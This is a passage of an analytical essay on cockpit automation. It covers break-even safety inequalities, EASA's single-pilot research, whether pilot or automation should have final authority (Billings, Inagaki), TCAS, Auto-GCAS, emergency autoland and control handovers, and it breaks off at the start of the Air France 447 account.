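In an experiment published in 2014 by Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand flying had held up fairly well, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Crews need these skills after their navigation system fails, and the results suggest that airlines cannot preserve them just by having pilots hand-fly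 more often with the map on.

### A break-even test

The benefit of automating a function and the harm from new errors can be put into one inequality. Suppose that pilots make fatal errors in the function at a rate of h per flight, and automation removes a fraction r of them. The automation also gives misleading guidance at a rate of m per flight, and the crew fails to catch a fraction q of those cases in time. If every uncaught case causes a crash, automation makes flying safer only if:

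r × h > m × q

As an illustration, if h is one in ten million, r is 0.8 and m is one in a million, the break-even value of q is (0.8 × 10⁻⁷) / 10⁻⁶, or 0.08. The function helps if crews miss fewer than 8% of its misleading outputs and does harm if they miss more. The table gives the result per billion flights.

| Share missed (q) | Crashes prevented | Crashes caused | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
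| 2% | 80 | 20 | 60 fewer |
| 5% | 80 | 50 | 30 fewer |
| 8% | 80 | 80 | No change |
| 15% | 80 | 150 | 70 more |

When the function is new, crews may distrust it and check it against the radio aids, missing only 5% of its errors. After several years without trouble, they may miss 15%. At 2025 traffic levels, that change would take the same equipment from preventing about one crash a year to causing nearly three. A trial in the first year would therefore underestimate q, the share of errors that crews miss.

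The test matters most when the designer has justified a less severe rating by assuming that pilots will notice errors, because whether the function should exist then depends on the same assumption. With these figures, a function that meets the catastrophic limit helps even if crews never catch an error. At the looser limit for a major rating, the break-even q for a one-hour flight drops to 0.008, so crews have to catch more than 99% of the errors for the function to help.

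All four quantities are uncertain. If the true rate of fatal pilot errors is half the assumed rate, the break-even q falls from 8% to 4%, and a function with a q of 5% that seemed worth automating no longer is. A designer needs q to be well below the break-even value before treating the result as a reason to automate.

### Reasons to automate more

Wiener and Curry attributed more than half of accidents to human error, though they warned that the term can also cover mistakes by controllers, forecasters and mechanics. A function that removed most fatal navigation errors would save many lives, even if it occasionally caused a new kind of accident.

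Pilots also get tired. In a survey by the European Cockpit Association, covered in the German article *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines*, three out of four European pilots reported microsleeps in the cockpit. The association is a federation of pilots' unions and has an interest in publicising fatigue, but this finding weakens the idea that pilots are dependable monitors. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million. Medical screening cannot predict more than half of all incapacitations.

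Some failures develop within seconds, too quickly for a person to respond. Although Bainbridge described how automation can create problems for human operators, she argued that these failures need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. In her view, if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system.

If nobody aboard can fly, the aircraft will almost certainly crash without automation, so an emergency system that takes control and lands safely nine times out of ten is a large improvement. The same system would be a poor choice for ordinary flights, because pilots land safely far more often than that.

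Bainbridge's argument can also support full automation. Complacency and lost skill matter only while a person is the fallback, so the remedy may be to automate the function completely. This reasoning is logically sound, and it fits the yaw damper, which suppresses a side-to-side oscillation too fast for most pilots to control. But without a human fallback, the automation must meet the catastrophic limit alone and handle situations its designers did not foresee. Until engineers can show that it does, a partly automated function with a well-practised crew may be safer than a fully automated one.

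### Counting the accidents that pilots prevent

Accident statistics include pilots' errors but rarely the accidents pilots prevent. If a pilot notices a wrong altitude and corrects it, the flight lands normally and may leave no report. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, a Lion Air crew prevented an accident by using the cutout switches. That flight would have attracted little attention if the next one had landed safely.

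Taking pilots out of a function removes their saves as well as their errors. In the break-even test, r and q both become 1, because there are no pilot errors left and nobody to catch the machine's. If pilots also rescue the aircraft from other hazards at a rate of s per flight, and the automation fails to handle a fraction u of those, full automation is safer only if:

h > m + s × u

Suppose h is still one in ten million, the function meets a limit of one misleading output per billion flights, and, again for illustration, pilots save one flight in 100,000. Over a billion flights, removing the pilots prevents 100 crashes but also removes the 10,000 saves they would have made. Flying becomes more dangerous if the automation handles 98% of those 10,000 situations, because the other 2% cause 200 crashes, but much safer if it handles 99.9%, because only ten crashes follow. The accident record,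 which supplies h, contains almost no information about which of these rates is true.

Advocates of automation reply that the number of accidents pilots prevent can be estimated, and they are partly right. Aircraft record many equipment faults whether or not they lead to anything, and engineers can replay a fault in a simulator without the pilot's response. In Airbus's low-altitude simulations of the Qantas flight 72 failure, the aircraft lost little height without any help from the pilots, which is evidence that not every recovery is a narrow escape.

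The method works less well for judgement. When a crew avoids a storm early or questions a strange clearance, the flight recorder shows no fault, and nobody knows what the automation would have done. A rough count of saves is also not precise enough, because the decision in the example depends on whether the automation handles more or less than 99% of the situations.

### Could one pilot fly an airliner in cruise?

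The debate over smaller airline crews involves the same disagreement. EU rules require two pilots on airline flights in any jet, or in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other rests. Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would go further, putting one pilot in charge from take-off to landing.

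Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of the cruise concept. Airbus argued that crews could organise their time in the cockpit better. According to Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023), the company said it was not studying flights flown entirely by one pilot. An industry source said the A350 would get extra automatic protection against fire and engine failure, and an autopilot that stays available in more situations.

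Airlines already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and pilots take turns resting on long flights with extra crew. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether the proposed change would be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and ran two sets of simulator experiments. The concept they tested kept one pilot out of the cockpit for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and a briefing at the end.

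Some of the findings were favourable. During the solo period in an A320 simulator, pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when that fire started, and there were few participants.

Other results were more worrying:

- **Fatigue.** 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Several pilots believed that they had briefly fallen asleep.
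- **Waking up.** Earlier research suggests that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, though the simulator experiment found no effect on performance. Pilots found it unrealistic to stay out of an emergency for a fixed recovery time, especially if the one waking up was the captain.
- **Loss of cabin pressure.** At 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake and put on a mask in that time.
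- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots go on average a little more than two hours between them, which is less than the planned 150 minutes.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports experiments that tested workload, awareness and decision-making, including how pilots dealt with failures. In one, a lone pilot facing a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport, and the error was discovered only after the other pilot returned and the two reviewed the decision together. A single case can't show how often a second pilot catches such an error, but accident statistics leave out errors caught this way.

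Rutten and colleagues also name a false position caused by GPS spoofing among the failures that are hardest to detect. The break-even test shows how much a second pilot could help here. Suppose that a lone pilot misses 10% of misleading outputs and a colleague would catch half of those. Adding the colleague would lower q from 10% to 5%, and the function in the earlier example would go from causing more crashes than it prevents to preventing more than it causes.

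Incapacitation also sets a demanding requirement. If the one-in-a-million figure applies per hour, a lone pilot will be incapacitated in about one in 400,000 solo periods of 150 minutes. To keep the resulting crashes below one per billion hours, the autopilot, detection system and resting pilot together must fail in no more than one in 1,000 of these cases. In an older simulator study cited by Rutten and colleagues, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation as well as another pilot can. A cabin crew member could check on the pilot every 15 minutes but might miss the subtler signs, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew.

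Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not show the concept to be unsafe. The manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, and EASA stresses that the study took current cockpits as its reference. Yet the burden of proof lies with those who want the change, so a lack of evidence is enough to keep the present rule. For flights with a single pilot throughout, the project made only a preliminary list of risks.

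### Unions, regulators and the position in 2026

Pilots' unions oppose both concepts. ECA argues that the real aim of one-pilot cruise is to extend the legal limits on flying time by giving pilots longer rests in flight. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators relaxed those limits, and found no sign that regulators planned to do so. The unions' suspicion about motives is therefore reasonable, but it is not evidence about whether the technology would work.

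In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a campaign led by pilots' associations to keep at least two pilots on every passenger flight deck. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes Jason Ambrosi, president of the US Air Line Pilots Association, as saying that two pilots check each other's work, share the workload when something goes wrong and can take over from each other. His first and last points match the gaps that EASA's researchers found in cross-checking and pilot incapacitation. The federation says it supports automation that assists a two-pilot crew, so the dispute is mainly about whether new systems should assist both pilots or replace one of them.

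Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA had postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. Its rulemaking now concentrates on a "smart cockpit" for normal two-pilot flights, with tools that reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness. EASA will consider new crewing arrangements only if these tools prove beneficial on those flights. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expected projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly, which develops advanced automation, to stay at the research stage for some years without regulatory support.

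Comoglio (2026) reports in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* that the US FAA recently ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let certain business jets fly with one pilot. The decision affects about 1,250 aircraft and doesn't apply to airliners.

EASA's plan to test new cockpit systems with two pilots aboard is a sensible way to measure how often the systems give misleading guidance, because a crew can catch the errors while engineers count them. The tests cannot directly measure what share of those errors a tired pilot, alone for two and a half hours, would miss. Manufacturers will have to estimate that share in simulators before they can argue for removing the second pilot.

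## Deciding who has the final say when there are only seconds

Even with pilots in the cockpit, an aircraft needs a rule for whose decision counts when they disagree with the automation or do nothing. Civil aviation has traditionally given the pilot final authority. Automation may advise the pilot or act on the pilot's behalf, but the pilot can refuse the advice and cancel the action. In the last seconds before a collision, however, the pilot may not have enough time to use that authority.

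### The case for the pilot

Billings based the principle on responsibility. US regulations hold the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and give that pilot almost unlimited authority. Billings reasoned that a responsible pilot must be in command, that commanding requires being involved in the operation, and that being involved requires being informed about it. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably. Because pilots make mistakes, Billings wanted the automation to monitor them too.

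Another reason is that flights run into situations nobody planned for. One of Billings's examples is a United Airlines DC-10 whose tail engine broke apart in 1989. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, which left the crew without normal flight controls. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft broke up on landing, but more than 180 of the 296 people aboard survived. No procedure existed for this failure, so an automatic system with final authority would have had no suitable response.

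Automation can also be wrong about an ordinary situation. Billings warned that flight-critical computers are likely to fail in unpredicted ways at unpredictable times. Two 737 MAX aircraft later crashed after an automatic function on each acted on data from one faulty sensor.

The stronger reasons for leaving the final say to the pilot are that a computer can't be relied on to recognise a failure its designers never imagined, or to correct the reading of a broken sensor. No law can fix either problem. The argument from responsibility is weaker because lawmakers could make manufacturers responsible for whatever their systems do.

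### Inagaki's objection

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has argued since the 1990s that the principle is right only in some situations. In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (1995), he modelled a person supervising a large system who may distrust its warnings or misread the situation. He concluded that responsibility should move between person and computer as circumstances change.

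The objection is that people can hold authority without being able to use it. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, point out that an operator may overlook a danger, misunderstand it, or fail to foresee where it leads. Even an operator who understands everything may run out of time. They argue that it may then be unwise to blame the operator just for having had full authority. Responsibility thus becomes a reason against Billings's position, because a pilot who cannot act in time is still held responsible.

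Asking for help also takes time. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) cites the engineer William Rouse's observation that a person with enough spare capacity to instruct and supervise an aid could probably do the task without it. Inagaki also cites an experiment in which tired people were less likely to switch automation on, even when they were supposed to.

*Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation* (Inagaki, 2006) reports that in 359 head-on and rear-end car collisions in Japan, 38% of drivers neither braked nor steered. Drivers have much less training than airline pilots, and a collision warning gives them a few seconds at most. A TCAS order comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would pass closest, and an urgent terrain warning comes 20 to 30 seconds before impact. By Inagaki's comparison, the case for overriding the human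 is therefore weaker in an airliner than in a car.

Trained pilots still sometimes respond late or wrongly. Inagaki cites a study of commercial jets that flew into terrain while under the pilots' control between 1987 and 1996. In 30% of these accidents, the warning system failed to detect the ground ahead, and another 38% involved a late warning or an improper response by the pilot. Stored terrain maps have since allowed warning systems to alert crews earlier and show them why the alarm is sounding, but the pilot still has to pull up.

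Billings's and Inagaki's views are closer than they first appear. Billings wrote that automation should never assume command "except in pre-defined situations", and Inagaki noted in 2006 that nobody had yet fully worked out what those situations are.

### The time budget

A pilot can hold the final say only if there is enough time for the whole response:

time available > detection + decision + action + aircraft response

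Suppose an airliner is flying level at 240 knots, or about 123 metres a second, towards a steep ridge that rises 300 metres above it. The pilot pulls up at 1.5 g, which turns the flight path upwards by ten degrees in about 4.4 seconds and gains 47 metres. The aircraft then climbs at about 21 metres a second and needs another 11.8 seconds to gain the remaining 253 metres. It therefore reaches the height of the ridge 16.2 seconds after the pilot starts to pull up.

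Assume, for illustration, that the pilot takes one second to notice the warning, three to decide that it is real, and one to pull back. With the 16.2 seconds needed for the manoeuvre itself, the total is 21.2 seconds. The aircraft clears the ridge with 3.8 seconds to spare if the warning comes 25 seconds before impact, but the pilot is 1.2 seconds too late if it comes 20 seconds before. A computer that begins the same manoeuvre within half a second needs at most 16.7 seconds and would clear the ridge in both cases.

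An earlier warning would also solve the problem, but it would cause more false alarms. Forty seconds before impact, the aircraft is still almost five kilometres from the ridge, and on many normal arrivals it would turn away before getting there. More false alarms would give pilots more reason to doubt the real ones.

Moving the aircraft takes most of the 21.2 seconds. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, pulled up as soon as the terrain warning sounded but left the speed brakes, wing panels that add drag and reduce lift, extended. The aircraft hit the mountain. Inagaki thinks the crew could have cleared it if the speed brakes had retracted automatically when the pilots applied full thrust. Automatic retraction seems reasonable because it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes at once. It would give a computer authority over one control and leave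 the manoeuvre to the pilots.

The time budget also shows that the pilot and the computer can share the final say. With a warning at 25 seconds, the computer can wait 8.3 seconds for the pilot to respond and still clear the ridge by itself. If the pilot can also cancel the automatic pull-up, the pilot keeps full authority over the aircraft, but failing to respond no longer causes a crash.

### An engine failure during take-off

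Inagaki's most detailed work on final authority concerns engine failures during take-off. The decision to stop or continue depends on a speed called V1, which the crew calculates before each flight. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin braking and still stop on the runway, and the lowest at which the aircraft can continue with one failed engine and be 35 feet up by the runway's end. The rule is to stop if the engine fails below V1 and to continue if it fails above.

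Near V1, the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and pull back the throttles. An FAA study cited by Inagaki found that 58% of overruns after rejected take-offs between 1959 and 1990 followed an inappropriate decision to stop above V1.

The model, which Inagaki published in full in 2000, starts from the moment an engine failure alert appears. It assumes that:

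- the alert may be false;
- the pilot may misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure;
- the pilot may hesitate;
- a wrong or late decision causes a loss that depends on the circumstances.

The model compares the expected loss when the pilot is in charge with the expected loss when the computer is in charge. Expected loss is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. The simplified version below has the same components, but its numbers are invented.

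**How far to trust the alert.** Let f be the chance that an engine fails during the take-off run, d the chance that the sensor reports a real failure, and a the chance of an alert when the engine is fine. The probability p that an alert is real is then:

p = d × f / (d × f + a × (1 − f))

If an engine fails on one take-off in a million, and a sensor detects 99% of failures but also gives a false alert on one take-off in a million, about half of the sensor's alerts will be false. This is because real failures are as rare as false alerts.

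The loss from each mistake is measured as a multiple of the loss from an unnecessary stop. V1 is 140 knots, and the aircraft gains four knots a second.

| Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|
| Stopping in time when the engine is fine | 1 |
| Continuing from just below V1 with a failed engine | 2 |
| Continuing from 100 knots with a failed engine | 20 |
| Starting to brake after V1 | 100 |

A correct decision made in time adds no loss.

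**At 100 knots, ten seconds before V1.** The computer cannot tell a real alert from a false one, so it always stops. Its expected loss is (1 − p) × 1, or 0.5. The pilot can look at the gauges and feel whether the aircraft is swerving. Let r be the share of false alerts the pilot recognises, say 0.8, and m the share of real ones the pilot wrongly dismisses, say 0.01:

pilot's expected loss = (1 − p) × (1 − r) × 1 + p × m × 20 = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2

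The pilot should be in charge here, because there is time to use the extra information.

**At 136 knots, one second before V1.** It is now too late for the pilot to complete the four tasks. The computer always continues, at an expected loss of p × 2, or 1. Let q be the chance that the pilot hesitates and then brakes after V1. If q is 0.1:

pilot's expected loss = q × 100 + (1 − q) × p × 2 = 10 + 0.9 = 10.9

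The computer should be in charge here.

While there is still time to stop, the pilot's ability to spot false alerts is worth 0.3 of an unnecessary stop (0.5 minus 0.2). If an overrun is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the computer should take over once the chance of a late stop exceeds about 0.3%. If an overrun is only ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 3%.

Inagaki proved the same pattern for his own model. The pilot should decide far below V1, and the computer should decide close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, the answer depends on the situation. A rule that always favours either the pilot or the computer is therefore wrong.

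The result assumes that the aircraft can fly once it passes V1. If birds have damaged both engines, continuing may be far worse than running off the end of the runway. Suppose the loss from forcing such an aircraft into the air is 1,000, and the pilot would recognise the problem and stop. With the numbers above, the pilot should keep the decision even at 136 knots if more than about 1% of alerts are of this kind. The unforeseen situations Billings describes can therefore justify leaving the decision with the pilot, despite the risk of hesitation, even if they are rare.

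### Better displays and simpler rules

Another remedy for hesitation is to leave the decision with the pilot but give clearer instructions. Inagaki noticed that the usual "engine failure" message means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it, so the pilot has to interpret it with only seconds to decide. He and his colleagues built a simulator of a twin-engine aircraft and tested a display that showed "go" or "abort" instead. The display significantly reduced overruns but did not eliminate them.

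The experiment also included a computer that could take control and continue the take-off when it calculated that the pilot could no longer start braking before V1. This design had no overruns. The result supports the model, but it cannot show how rare overruns would be in service. Even 300 simulated take-offs without an overrun would be evidence only that the rate is below about one in 100.

Airlines have made overruns after a rejected take-off rare while leaving the decision to stop with the pilot. The insurance broker Gallagher (2026) attributes the improvement to training that made pilots "go-minded" instead of "stop-minded", and to automatic brakes and spoilers that stop the aircraft faster once the pilot has decided. Captains commonly take their hand off the throttles at V1, which makes a late stop less likely.

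The airlines' solution supports part of Inagaki's argument. The captain still has the authority, but the rule leaves little to judge in the last second. A designer can achieve this with training, a display or a computer. Training and displays avoid the risk that a computer will force the wrong action.

The take-off model also applies to guidance near the ground. On an approach, the alert might be a warning that the aircraft has left its path, and the late action would be a go-around begun too low. The crew has time to compare the warning with other instruments at 1,000 feet but not at 50 feet, so the case for an automatic response is stronger at the lower height. But an automatic response requires a trustworthy alert. At Munich, all three receivers picked up the same bent beam, so giving the autopilot authority to go around would not have helped unless something else had detected the error.

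### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were flying at the same height over southern Germany on crossing paths. About 43 seconds before they collided, a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller. The aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people aboard.

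The combination of manoeuvres TCAS chose would have separated the aircraft. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, uses the accident to show that even professional crews may respond inappropriately, and notes that TCAS had no authority to make them comply. But the Tupolev's pilots had incompatible orders from TCAS and from a controller with authority over their altitude, so slowness or carelessness alone does not explain their response. The BFU, which investigated the accident, found that the international rules and the operating instructions for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

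ICAO then stated explicitly that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

The TCAS order has to take priority because the two aircraft's units coordinate with each other. A climb is safe for one aircraft only if the other does not climb too, so a crew that chooses its own maneuver can undo the other crew's correct response. The controller also has less information. Kakimoto's *A Role of Ergonomics in Aviation Systems* describes a near collision in Japan in which both aircraft received TCAS orders but controllers could not see those orders on radar, and it discusses sending them to the controllers' screens.

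Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds of a TCAS order. Starting with the A380, Airbus has let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, though the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot.

### Fighters that pull up by themselves

Fighter pilots often fly fast near the ground, and a hard turn can make them lose consciousness. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. As Inagaki describes the design, the system first gives a "pull up" warning. If the pilot pulls up hard enough, it does nothing more. Otherwise it takes control and returns it once the ground is no longer a threat. On Sheridan's scale, this is a change from step 4 to step 6 for a few seconds.

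The developers gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not impeding the pilot, and third to preventing collisions. Pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting low-level flying, which would have left them without its protection. The computer therefore waits until almost the last moment at which its manoeuvre will work, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. The pilot can override it with a switch on the control stick.

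The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16s in 2014 and later on F-35s. In 2016, a trainee F-16 pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived at more than 600 knots before the system pulled it out. Lockheed Martin, which makes both aircraft, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. In several of these cases the pilot was unconscious or disoriented, so a warning alone would probably not have been enough.

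This record doesn't show that airliners should have the same system, because they take much longer to climb away from danger. A fighter flying level at 390 knots and pulling 5 g gains 300 metres in about four seconds, while the airliner in the earlier example needs 16. An automatic system on the airliner would have to act much sooner, when the crew might still have a good reason for the flight path, and would interrupt safe flights more often.

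### Emergency autoland

Some light and business aircraft can land themselves if the pilot cannot. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020 for the single-engine Piper M600, starts when someone aboard presses a guarded button. It can also start automatically if it detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. It picks a runway based on weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, transmits emergency messages, lands, and stops the aircraft. A pilot who has recovered can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot.

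The first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air 200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers when the cabin lost pressure. The system engaged automatically because the cabin air had become dangerously thin, and it landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver with nobody hurt.

Early reports, based on automatic radio messages, said the pilot was incapacitated. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots had put on oxygen masks, remained able to fly, and chose to leave the system engaged while they monitored it. The company said they did so because of icing, mountains, cloud, the unknown cause of the pressure loss, and the system's all-or-nothing design. The Royal Australian Air Force uses the case to teach the importance of trust, fallback options and clear authority.

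The landing shows that the system can complete its task outside a test programme, but one success is little evidence of how often it will fail. It also shows that pilots can exercise final authority by choosing not to intervene. The computer had started the procedure because the pilots might have been incapacitated. They weren't, but the mistake was harmless because they could cancel the procedure and because landing was a reasonable response to the pressure loss.

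### When automation can have the final say

These systems give automation different amounts of authority, but they have several features in common.

| | TCAS order | Auto-GCAS | Emergency autoland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Another aircraft is on a collision course | The ground is seconds away and the pilot has not pulled up | Someone presses the button, or the pilot may be incapacitated |
| Action | Climb, descend or limit vertical speed | Roll upright and pull up | Fly to a runway and land |
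| Who flies it | Usually the pilot | Computer | Computer |
| Duration | Usually under a minute | Seconds | Until the aircraft has stopped |
| How the pilot can stop it | By not following it, which the rules allow only for safety | Switch on the stick | Autopilot disconnect |

Each of these systems has a narrow trigger and a response that designers worked out in advance. They intervene late and usually briefly. Autoland is the exception, since it may fly for many minutes and makes several navigation decisions. That is acceptable because there may be nobody aboard who can fly.

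The override has to work the way a pilot under pressure will try to use it. In 1994, an Airbus A300 pilot approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected the go-around mode. He knew the mode was on but did not follow the correct procedure to cancel it, and tried to push the nose down to land. He had the authority to land, but pushing on the controls did not disconnect the autopilot, which treated the push as a disturbance and countered it. The aircraft eventually stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

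Inagaki and Sheridan describe two ways to handle such a conflict in a car that detects an unsafe lane change. With hard protection, the driver's steering has no effect for a while. With soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can overpower it. This makes soft protection suitable when the sensors may be wrong, but less helpful when the driver is confidently making a mistake.

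### Why continuous navigation is different

Navigation over a whole flight seldom meets these conditions. Suppose the satellite position puts an aircraft one nautical mile left of its route, while the inertial unit puts it on the route. The disagreement clearly justifies an alert, but not a particular turn. Turning right corrects the error if the satellite position is right and creates one if it is wrong. A brief manoeuvre cannot solve the problem either, because the computer will need a correct position for the rest of the flight.

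There is usually time to leave the decision with the crew. In cruise, the pilots can compare radio aids or ask a controller while the aircraft continues on a safe heading. The case for automatic authority is stronger when the aircraft approaches high ground, but the task then is to avoid a collision. A designer can give a computer authority to climb away from a ridge without also letting it choose the route.

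Even that limited authority can do harm if the trigger is false. Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas for automatic braking in cars show what automatic action adds to a warning. Let D be the probability that the computer detects a real danger, N the probability that it correctly recognises that the human has not acted, and R the probability that the human responds to a warning in time. When the danger is real and the human has not acted:

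chance that a warning prevents the accident = D × N × R

chance that automatic action prevents it = D × N

If D and N are both 0.99 and R is 0.9, a warning prevents 88% of accidents and automatic action prevents 98%. In a real emergency, automatic action is at least as good as a warning, provided the manoeuvre works. But it removes the human's chance to ignore a false alarm.

Suppose a real terrain emergency occurs once in ten million flights, a false "pull up" order occurs once in 10,000 flights, and pilots recognise and ignore half of the false orders. Over ten million flights, automatic action would prevent about 0.1 more crashes than a warning would, but it would also perform 500 pull-ups that pilots would have refused. Automatic action would make flying more dangerous if more than about one in 5,000 of those unnecessary manoeuvres ended in a crash, for example through a stall or a collision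 with another aircraft.

Satellite interference makes that condition harder to meet. If spoofing makes false orders ten times as common, and pilots still ignore half of them, the acceptable crash risk falls to about one in 50,000 unnecessary pull-ups. The designer can reduce unnecessary pull-ups by requiring a second, independent source to confirm the danger before the computer acts. A radio altimeter can provide that confirmation over rising ground, but it may not detect a steep ridge ahead in time. In that case, a warning that leaves the pull-up to the pilot may be safer than an automatic manoeuvre triggered by a position the computer cannot check.

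## Designing the transfer of control in both directions

Navigation functions pass between the pilots and the autopilot several times on an ordinary flight, regardless of who has final authority. The pilots engage the autopilot after take-off, change what it follows, and usually take over to land. Sometimes the autopilot disconnects by itself and the pilots have to fly manually. A transfer can fail even when the pilots and the autopilot each do their part correctly, because it also depends on each having the right information about the other.

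Two pilots transfer control with a short exchange. One says "you have control" and keeps hold of the controls until the other replies "I have control".

### From pilot to autopilot

A transfer to a machine needs the same elements as the spoken exchange. When a pilot engages the autopilot to follow the programmed route, the steps are:

1. The pilot checks that the route is the intended one and that the aircraft is in trim, meaning that it would fly steadily with nobody touching the controls. The autopilot's computers check that their sensors agree.
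2. The pilot commands the transfer by pressing a switch.
3. The autopilot accepts by engaging. If it can't engage, the display makes that obvious.
4. The autopilot starts moving the controls from their current positions, without a jolt.
5. The display confirms that the autopilot is on and what it is following, and the pilot reads this aloud.
6. If any step fails, the pilot is still flying.

Under the FAA's guidance on certifying airliner autopilots, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the display has to show separately that the autopilot is on, because the position of the switch does not count as confirmation. The autopilot should also start in a mode compatible with the flight director, a pair of bars on the pilot's display that show where to point the nose. Modes that are steering the aircraft should appear in a different place and colour from modes that are only waiting to start.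 Even so, the FAA warns that busy crews have missed mode changes on the display, and that some changes may need an alert.

### From autopilot to pilot

To hand control to the pilots, the autopilot should detect that it is nearing a limit, alert them and display the reason. It should release the controls only after a pilot has taken hold of them and accepted, with the aircraft in trim, and the display should confirm who is flying. If nobody accepts, the autopilot should continue in the simplest mode that is still safe, such as holding the wings level.

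Handing control from the autopilot to the pilot is harder than the reverse because the pilot is usually less ready to receive it. The autopilot reads its sensors many times a second, and the pilot chooses a convenient moment to engage it. A failure usually determines when control returns to the pilot. The pilot may be reading a chart at the time, and must then work out what the autopilot was doing, what has gone wrong and how the aircraft will respond.

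The last step is also weaker, because an autopilot that has lost the data it steers by may be unable to keep flying, whereas a pilot whose autopilot will not engage can continue.

### How transfers go wrong

| Failure | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in control | Speed or height drifts while the crew assumes that the automation is holding it | San Francisco, 2013: the automatic throttle of an Asiana 777 had stopped controlling speed, and the crew thought it was still working |
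| Both in control | The controls feel heavy, or the aircraft resists | Nagoya, 1994: the pilot pushed the nose down against an autopilot in go-around mode |
| Wrong mode engaged | The aircraft smoothly follows a path nobody intended | Near Strasbourg, 1992: an Air Inter crew probably set a 3.3-degree descent in a mode that took it as 3,300 feet a minute |
| Returned out of trim | The aircraft rolls or pitches as soon as the autopilot lets go | Over the Pacific, 1985: a China Airlines 747 fell more than 30,000 feet after the captain disconnected an autopilot that had been countering a failed engine |
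| Returned with no explanation | Many alerts appear, and none gives the cause | Over the Atlantic, 2009: Air France 447 |
| Transfer nobody noticed | The aircraft slowly leaves its path and nobody reacts | The Everglades, 1972: a bump on the control column probably switched off an Eastern Air Lines autopilot's altitude hold |

According to FAA certification guidance, an autopilot should not disengage because a pilot bumps the column while getting into the seat, but should disengage when a pilot clearly means to overpower it, which on some aircraft takes about 25 pounds of force. If the pilot pushes with less force, the automatic trim should not work against the push and leave the aircraft dangerously out of trim. In normal conditions, disconnection should cause no more than a minor disturbance.

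These rules mostly concern how the aircraft moves during a transfer of control. They do much less to ensure that the pilots understand the situation they are taking over, and a lack of understanding was the larger problem on Air France 447.

### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. France's accident investigator, the BEA, published its final report on the flight in July 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres.

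At about 02:00 UTC, the captain left the cockpit to rest. He had implied, but not said in front of both copilots, that the one in the right seat would stand in for him. That copilot was flying and had 807 hours on the type, while the other had 4,479. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet on autopilot, in cloud and slight turbulence.

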